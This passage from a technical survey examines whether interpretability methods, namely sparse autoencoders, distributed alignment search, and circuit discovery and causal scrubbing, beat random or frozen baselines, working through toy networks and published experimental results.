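These tests cannot establish whether an SAE has found a model's real features, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also ran a positive control. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained four SAE designs on them, with settings that matched the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

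The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version of the test. So an SAE can find the features, at least in the simpler version, and the low figures do not hold for SAEs in general.

The test is demanding in one respect, because directions crowd together more when there are fewer dimensions. It has 32 features per dimension, the same ratio as the latents in the Gemma SAEs. But if its 3,200 directions are random, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about a third with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.09 for 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The test is also lenient in one respect, because its features occur independently, whereas concepts in real text tend to occur together.

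The team obtained a similar ranking on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with more realistic correlations. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between each true feature and the closest learned one was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 to 0.499 for the other three designs, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance. Chanin's audit of 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, used the same benchmark and found similarities of 0.56 to 0.79. The audit matched features differently, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but they leave open the possibility that the training recipe matters as much as the design.

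Reconstructing data well without recovering its true features is a known problem. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same data, and finding the right one is computationally hard. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using synthetic features that tend to occur together. None of 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstruction was nearly perfect. The best cosine similarity between an SAE direction and the true features was typically 0.5 to 0.7, and the SAEs used about ten times as many latents as there were features present.

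TopK did well on the synthetic data, but on Gemma's activations its frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK succeeded on the synthetic data only because that data was so simple. The Gemma results also fit another explanation. If good and mediocre dictionaries can get similar scores on the standard tests, TopK could have recovered more of Gemma's features than its frozen versions did without scoring any higher.

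### A random dictionary that lost

In other work, a learned SAE clearly beat a random one. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAEs to find the same item in two different notations, such as a theorem written in two formal proof languages. Their method runs each item through a language model, averages the SAE's latent activities over the tokens, and picks the candidate with the most similar list of activities. Before comparing the lists, it multiplies each latent's activity by a weight for rarity:

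weight = log(N / (1 + number of items that activate the latent)), or zero if this is negative

where N is the number of items. In a collection of 300 items, a latent that fires on all of them gets a weight of zero, and one that fires on five gets log(300/6), or about 3.9.

For the control, Yang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that also had 131,072 latents. They set a threshold so that an average of 122.6 latents were active per token, close to the learned encoder's 127.8. After getting their main results but before running the control, they wrote down a decision rule. If the learned SAE did significantly better than the random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 comparisons, they would keep the claim in their title. If the random dictionary was within noise of the learned SAE on at least eight, they would instead attribute the method's success to rarity weighting.

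The learned SAE did better than the random one in 16 of the 17 comparisons and tied in the other, which involved C# programs. The largest gaps were in formal mathematics. For theorems translated from Lean 4 to Metamath, the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right candidate always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) was 0.661 with the learned SAE and 0.146 with the random one.

The two dictionaries were not perfectly matched. Yang and colleagues report that they had a similar average number of active latents per token, but that the random one had a median of only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired in the sample used to set the threshold. The random dictionary was also a fairly weak baseline, since it did worse than the language model's raw activations on every task. But the learned SAE beat the raw activations on every task with this model, Gemma-2-9B.

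The learned dictionary's advantage also depended on rarity weighting. Without it, the random dictionary scored higher than the learned one on five of the 15 reported scores, including Lean 4 to Metamath (0.156 against 0.095), and most of the similarity between correct pairs came from latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. One of these, described as "mathematical or programming notation", was active on 99% of tokens. The learned dictionary contained rarer and more specific latents, but they had little influence until the weighting removed the common ones.

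This result is compatible with those of the frozen baselines. The random dictionary had no trained part, and the method uses only the encoder, so the closest baseline is the frozen encoder, which also did clearly worse on the tests that use the encoder.

### SAEs or their metrics

Korznikov and colleagues have drawn both stronger and weaker conclusions from the same experiments. The abstract listed with the November version still ends by suggesting that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The weaker conclusion also appears in the discussion in the November version, which calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against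 SAEs as a paradigm".

The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a score is poor evidence for a trained SAE if a partly random one scores nearly as well. The trained SAE may still have found real features that didn't raise its score. The synthetic experiments do count against SAEs themselves, since three designs missed more than 90% of the features present. How far this result applies to language models is unknown.

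Some tests do distinguish trained directions from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which a model had to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A frozen decoder was much worse than trained dictionaries for controlling the model's answer by changing only a few latents. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap on each metric separately, preferably over several seeds.

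## Matching a network to an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis, whereas sparse autoencoders are used to look for structure without one. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running, with named variables for its intermediate steps, and specifies which part of the activations holds each variable. The researcher then alters those activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Even random networks can pass this test if the researcher has enough freedom in deciding where the variables are, although passing looks like much stronger evidence than a probe's result, which can show only that information is present.

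### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are true. The proposed algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". The network receives x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false) and computes

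h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

An interchange intervention can test the natural guess that h₁ holds V₁. It runs the network on a base input, replaces h₁ with its value for a source input, and lets the network finish. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, V₁ becomes true in the algorithm and V₂ stays true, so the output should be "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the prediction fails.

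Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Here the outputs match for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 94%. A network that always output "false" would score 75%, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds.

The fault lies in the guess about h₁. The network has merely rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating them back gives

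y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

Swapping y₁ instead of h₁ produces the right answer for all 16 pairs. The network did contain V₁, but spread across both neurons.

### Learning the rotation

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k for each variable. A swap then changes the base activation to

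h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

where the rows of R are k perpendicular directions of length one. The network's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only R, so that the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. This linear version is still in use, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds a check on where an algorithm applies. After running DAS, it links two inputs if swapping works in both directions, and the resulting clusters separate the inputs that the algorithm explains well from those it explains poorly.

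Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal: (w = x) = (y = z). For an algorithm that computes both equalities first, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. For an alternative algorithm that stores only the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance.

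They also tested BERT after training it to classify whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", but adding "not" to both reverses the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. At layer 9, its IIA was 100%. (These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.) But the subspace for the second variable could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace was in effect recording both words rather than the relation between them, so even a perfect IIA had not settled what BERT represented.

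As a control for the equality task, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 input numbers. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. However, the rise in wide networks shows that a linear search can exploit random structure if there is enough of it.

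### Why an unrestricted map fits everything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. Any reversible map from activations to variables will do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
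2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption may sound demanding, but Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds for untrained transformers, if the arithmetic is exact.

A lookup table shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose the map gives every input its own code number and writes it twice, once in the part that stands for V₁ and once in the rest. After a swap, the first part holds the source's code and the second holds the base's. No ordinary input produces such a mismatched pair, so the designer of the map can translate it back into an unused activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and every swap succeeds. This requires only that the network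 have a distinct activation for each input and some way of reaching each output.

The lookup table also shows why the network has to solve the task. If the base and the source are the same input, their codes match and the table returns the original activation, so the network's own answer has to be right.

Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, so they also tried to train one.

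### Random language models that match

For the non-linear map, they used a reversible neural network, which can be run exactly backwards to turn the swapped variables into an activation again. On the equality task, the linear map's IIA fell sharply in the deeper layers, as in the original DAS study, but the non-linear map's was nearly perfect in all of them. A finding that the equalities were present in the first layer but not in the third would therefore have depended on the choice of map. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80%. In practice, the non-linear map did not fit every algorithm. Its IIA for the rival algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

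The experiments on language models used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models were given prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned this task. But with the non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

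These untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They still match the algorithm because the order of the names can be recovered from their activations, and the map can compute the rest.

IIA was measured on held-out examples that used the same names as the training examples. When the test set contained different names, IIA was low, so the map had apparently learned something specific to the training names rather than a general rule.

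### What a linear map rules out

A rotation can only pick out a few directions and replace the base's position along them with the source's. It cannot act as a lookup table, so the information must already lie along such directions in the network. In the largest Pythia model, which began to master the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. The linear map came close to that only at the end of training, and its IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

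A method that detects something learned should behave this way. Sutter and colleagues say the result inclines them to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can contribute part of the solution.

The more flexible the map, the less we can learn about the network from a high score. If exchanging single neurons is enough to swap a variable, the success is due almost entirely to the network rather than the map, but a failure means little, as the "and" network shows. With a sufficiently flexible non-linear map, success is almost guaranteed, so only a failure would be informative. A linear map is a compromise, but it relies on the network storing its variables along straight directions, and researchers have found features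 that are not stored that way. Choosing the capacity of a probe involves the same trade-off, and Sutter and colleagues note that research on probing never produced an agreed solution.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can give the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x by way of three neurons:

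h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron is disconnected, so it can't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output. Suppose x = 1 is the base and x = 5 is the source, and we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third neuron. The source is higher by 4 on the first neuron and equal on the second, so the swap adds 2 to each. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third neuron. The swap produces this output by using the difference between the inputs on the disconnected neuron to change the dormant one.

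Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using name-completion sentences like those in the Pythia experiments. Earlier research had found that attention components in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the first or second name is repeated, and that components in later layers use this information. Layer 8's MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons, lies between these two groups and seemed to play almost no part. Its output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

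The team used DAS to find a single direction for the signal in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They measured how often a swap had the intended effect of making the model predict the wrong name, and how much it reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

| What the team swapped | Reduction in the gap | IIA |
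|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, the effect came mostly from combining a disconnected part with a nearly dormant one, but in the residual stream, the effect remained after the irrelevant part was removed. These results come from sentences with new names, objects and wording, so the direction in the residual stream generalised in a way that Sutter's non-linear map did not.

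Makelov and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the MLP random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual size, and trained DAS on its activations. For each swap, they added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The direction found this way reduced the gap even more than the one from the trained MLP. The effect therefore depends less on what the MLP has learned than on its place between the components that produce the signal and those that use it. Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the residual stream and checking its results with other kinds of evidence.

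### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, responded within months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion", arguing that the directions are real features of how the network responds.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is the obvious carrier of the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Without that part, the remaining (0, 0.4, 0.2) raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. Rescaling this remainder to length one, as the original code does, restores the full effect and brings the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. Rescaling also restores the full effect of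 the supposedly illusory direction, because the output depends on activations along only one direction and both remainders point along it. With or without rescaling, the test cannot pick out the third neuron in this example. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where a rotation of the neurons swaps the two directions.

The reply is more convincing about GPT-2. An IIA of 4.2%, in a model that gets about 91% of these sentences right, would normally count as a failure to find the variable. A large percentage reduction in the gap can leave the prediction unchanged. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the gap halves but the model still predicts the right name. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so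 three effects of this size together would change the answer.

They had also used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 model give one landmark's location when asked about another. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. A direction that always produces the source's answer would pass this test, whatever facts the model encodes.

The two teams mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about whether a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate can be part of an explanation. The random MLP test answers a narrower question. If a direction works equally well when the MLP's weights are random, its success cannot be evidence of what that MLP learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes such problems as overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce a behaviour. Restricting the form of the explanation does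 not solve this, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions. Removing the disconnected part of a direction is one example.

### Randomising BERT

Geiger and colleagues had not tested their main language result on a random network. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a 2026 blog post by a single researcher, reports such a test. It first repeated the BERT experiment with three random seeds and got IIAs of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952, somewhat below the original 1.00. On an untrained BERT, IIA was 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 with subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The linear method therefore passed the full-randomisation test by a wide margin.

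The second test followed the 2018 saliency study and randomised the trained model starting from the output end. The task score is F1, averaged over the two possible answers.

| Randomised so far | Task score | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Final classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Also layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Also layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Also layer 9, where the swap takes place | 0.333 | 0.551 |
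| Also layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Also layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

IIA then stayed between 0.33 and 0.42 until all the weights were random. The third test kept the trained BERT but changed the target. IIA was 0.507 with shuffled labels and 0.503 with two random variables in place of negation and word meaning. The post counts all three tests as passes.

It also says the untrained model's IIA is below chance, which it takes to be 0.50. But a model that gives the same answer to every question gets an average F1 of 0.333 if the two answers are equally common. If the post calculated IIA in the same way, the untrained BERT was probably giving nearly the same answer whatever the researcher swapped. The result would still be a pass, but an easy one, because the swaps would have had so little effect on the output.

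The middle rows are less reassuring. With layer 11 randomised, the model apparently gave the same answer to every ordinary input, yet swaps at layer 9 still reached an IIA of 0.682. The layers up to layer 9 were intact, so the information was still available there, and the learned rotation could evidently control the output despite the random weights in layer 11. The post also reports that IIA in the original equality experiment rose to 0.64 on an untrained network whose hidden layer was 256 times as wide as its input. An IIA of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a network runs an algorithm, even when the map is linear.

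The post acknowledges that its tests covered only obviously wrong algorithms. The original study includes a more plausible rival, which stores only the identity of the first word. This rival reached an IIA of up to 0.96 at layer 9, compared with 1.00 for the preferred algorithm. The difference is half the spread between the replication's three seeds.

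## Circuits compared with random circuits

Researchers using causal abstraction start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. In circuit discovery, they first find the components and connections that carry out a task, then try to work out what those parts compute. They test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking that the circuit still performs the task. Other subsets of the network may pass the same test, so some researchers also compare the circuit with random ones.

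### Finding and scoring a circuit

Researchers treat the language model as a graph. The nodes are usually its MLP layers and attention heads (the units that make up each layer's attention), and an edge connects each node to every later node that takes its output as input. Researchers choose a narrow task and write pairs of prompts. In the Greater-Than task, a clean prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a later year. The corrupted prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, so almost any ending makes sense.

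To measure how much an edge matters, researchers run the clean prompt but give that edge the value it has for the corrupted prompt, and record how much the output changes. Repeating this for every edge and prompt takes a lot of compute. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a popular shortcut, estimates the change as the difference between the two values times the gradient of the output. The edges with the highest scores, averaged over prompts, form the circuit.

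Testing the circuit means replacing the values on every edge outside it. Zero ablation sets them to zero, mean ablation uses their average, and resampling takes them from another input, such as the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the original behaviour remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces circuits for the concept of being alive, defines it as

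faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. If the gap is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 85%. The study enlarges each circuit until it reaches that figure. Since the whole network scores 100% by definition, some circuit will always get there, and the informative number is how few edges it needs.

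Even a small circuit may score highly because of the search that found it. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work that found subnetworks inside untrained networks that were about as accurate as a fully trained network. Choosing which connections to keep can therefore achieve much of what training does.

The score also depends on how researchers disable, or ablate, the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation had large effects on the score. The higher-scoring of two circuits is also not reliably the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts. In one setting, choosing the more faithful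 circuit from such pairs lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The Greater-Than circuit and the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which completes sentences with the right name, come from GPT-2 small. Two others come from smaller transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function, and the induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The last two are positive controls, made by compiling a known program into a transformer's weights.

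Three strict tests describe an ideal circuit.

1. **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. Shi and colleagues allowed a range of 40% to 60%.
2. **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
3. **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges, which they assumed to be irrelevant. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if its removal has a larger effect than these in significantly fewer than 90% of draws.

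Two more flexible tests use random circuits, built from random paths between the model's input and output.

4. **Sufficiency.** The circuit should be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size.
5. **Partial necessity.** Removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random one, at least 90% of the time.

The team drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. A circuit has to outperform at least 96 of them for the result to show, at the 5% level, that it outperforms more than 90% of random circuits in general.

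The compiled circuits passed all the strict tests. The others did much worse.

| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it outscored the model | Independence, p-value | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | Fails; about 20% of edges removable |
| Greater-Than | 7% | 0.000 | Fails; about 50% of edges removable |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Passes |

All four circuits fail the equivalence test, and only the induction circuit passes the independence test. That pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the test detects no dependence, and the induction dataset has only 40 passages of text. (The p-value of 0.000 is the unadjusted share of reshuffled datasets that matched the real one, a practice Phipson and Smyth warn against.) The main text counts the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix excludes it and reports that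 fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model, and the other two circuits beat random circuits 30% the size of the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random subnetworks.

A random circuit that keeps 90% of a model's edges has probably still lost some that the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and the random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, it keeps all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The more edges a task needs, the easier it is for the circuit being tested to outperform a random one.

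In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from the circuit being tested, the docstring circuit no longer passed. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only when the team took replacement values from corrupted prompts, not when it used zeros. The team concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

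These controls use a trained model, as do the random-direction baselines for neurons, so they don't test whether the discovery method would also find a convincing circuit in an untrained model. The comparison is also uneven because researchers searched for the published circuit but sampled the random ones without searching. A full randomisation test would repeat the search on every null model and compare the best circuits found.

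Other papers have used easier versions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. Random edges may not form a path from input to output, a problem that Shi's random paths avoid. The test also can't rank the circuits, because they all got a perfect score. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used Shi's test with a threshold of 80%, but made only ten random draws. A circuit that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would win all ten comparisons with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so even a perfect record would not be significant at the 5% level.

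### Two pathways that do the same job

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data and perfect measurements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network whose single input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, copy X, and the output, "A or B", always equals X.

A circuit here is any subset of the two nodes, with the nodes outside it set to zero. The circuit {A} sets B to 0 and outputs "A or 0", which equals X. The circuit {B} outputs X for the same reason, and {A, B} is the whole network, so all three are perfectly faithful. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1.

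Preferring smaller circuits eliminates {A, B} but gives no reason to choose {A} over {B}. Swapping the names of the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that doesn't depend on their names must score {A} and {B} equally. The smaller circuits are also misleading, since each omits a node that is just as active as the one it includes.

Forcing a node to a value provides new evidence. If a researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1 for either input. The circuit {A} predicts this correctly. The circuit {B} still predicts X, because node A is already disabled in it. The table gives each output for X = 0, then for X = 1.

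| Circuit | Nothing forced | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| {A, B} | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| {A} | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| {B} | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Empty | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Forcing A rules out {B} and forcing B rules out {A}, so only {A, B} matches the network in every case. Interchange interventions can distinguish the candidates in the same way, because setting A to 1 gives it the value it has when X is 1.

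The example also shows that two of the ideals behind Shi's tests can conflict. One is that removing a circuit should destroy the ability, and the other is that a circuit should have no redundant parts. No circuit in this network satisfies both, since {A} fails the first because B preserves the ability, and {A, B} fails the second because either node is enough. Language models can have backup pathways too. Researchers have removed apparently important components and found that others compensated, which they call the hydra effect.

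One common check is to remove the circuit and test whether the rest of the model can still do the task. This check would correctly reject {A} here, but it may not distinguish between candidate circuits in a larger model. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the rest of the model scored close to random whichever discovery method had produced the removed circuit, although the circuits differed in faithfulness.

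### Causal scrubbing

In the two-pathway network, the circuit {A} gets a perfect score partly because zero is a harmless value for B. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, uses values from other inputs instead of zero. Researchers state which parts of a network compute which intermediate results, and the method replaces every activation that should be interchangeable if they are right.

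Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first is above 3, node B checks whether the second is above 3, and node D checks whether either condition holds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another node, C, are irrelevant.

The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping A's activation between these inputs should be harmless. Swapping D's activation should also be harmless, since at least one condition holds in each input. Swapping B's activation is not allowed, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C can take its activation from any input. The method works back from the output, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, and measures how much worse the network performs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

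In the two-pathway network, this test rejects {A}. Because {A} treats B as irrelevant, the test can take B's value from a random input X′. The output then becomes "X or X′", which is wrong when X is 0 and X′ is 1. If X is 1 with probability p, the error rate is p(1 − p), or 25% when both values are equally common. The hypothesis that both nodes carry X passes, because it only allows replacements from inputs with the same X.

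Redwood Research argues that resampling also tests the right claim. A network may work only if a component stays within its usual range, even if that component carries no information about the task. Setting the component to zero can then do damage that isn't evidence about the hypothesis. Using its value from another input keeps it within the usual range and removes only its connection with the current input.

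The team applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced and to induction in a two-layer language model. They acknowledge that it can't rule out every wrong hypothesis, because it tests only which inputs a component treats as equivalent.

### Counting every explanation

Two pathways give three faithful circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the faithful circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example uses two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

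They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Several gates often fit the same neuron. For example, if a neuron's value is 0 when neither input is on, 0.4 when one is and 1 when both are, it computes "or" with a cut-off of 0.2 and "and" with a cut-off of 0.7. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

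Next, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its variables. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to assign variables to neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

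Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, the team tested 56 formulas and four fitted. One was "A or B, but not both", and another was "not (both or neither)". Both can use the same two neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. Other differences are real. The same network had two neurons that could each serve as "A or B", much like the two pathways above.

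Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These explanations describe an ability the networks actually have, and finding them shows that the ambiguity doesn't depend on training.

How far this applies to language models is unknown. Networks trained on more gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, so a model that performs many tasks may also have fewer. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had many. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and each could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers to form a complete one.

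### Circuits that change with the settings

Researchers can't count every circuit in a large model, but they can repeat a search and check whether it returns the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

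When they resampled the prompts with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them each time, the average index was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The average was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. They tentatively suggest requiring an index of at least 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, before calling a circuit stable.

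Changing the analysis settings had a larger effect. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an index of 0.086. The maximum possible index for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. Yet the two circuits matched the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%, so neither is preferable on faithfulness.

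The IOI result looks similar but is weaker evidence. The index fell to 0.071, with only one edge shared, but both circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 69% of inputs. Because neither search found a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour, there was little reason to expect the two circuits to overlap.

Part of the instability comes from EAP's approximation. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average, while EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. More data or better estimates could therefore make circuits more stable. Méloux and colleagues note that we would expect instability if several circuits fit equally well, but that instability doesn't prove that they do.

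A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts used for scoring. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), three GPT-2 circuits for IOI, discovered on different versions of the task, all had their lowest faithfulness on sentences with three people, including the circuit discovered on those sentences.

### Attribution graphs

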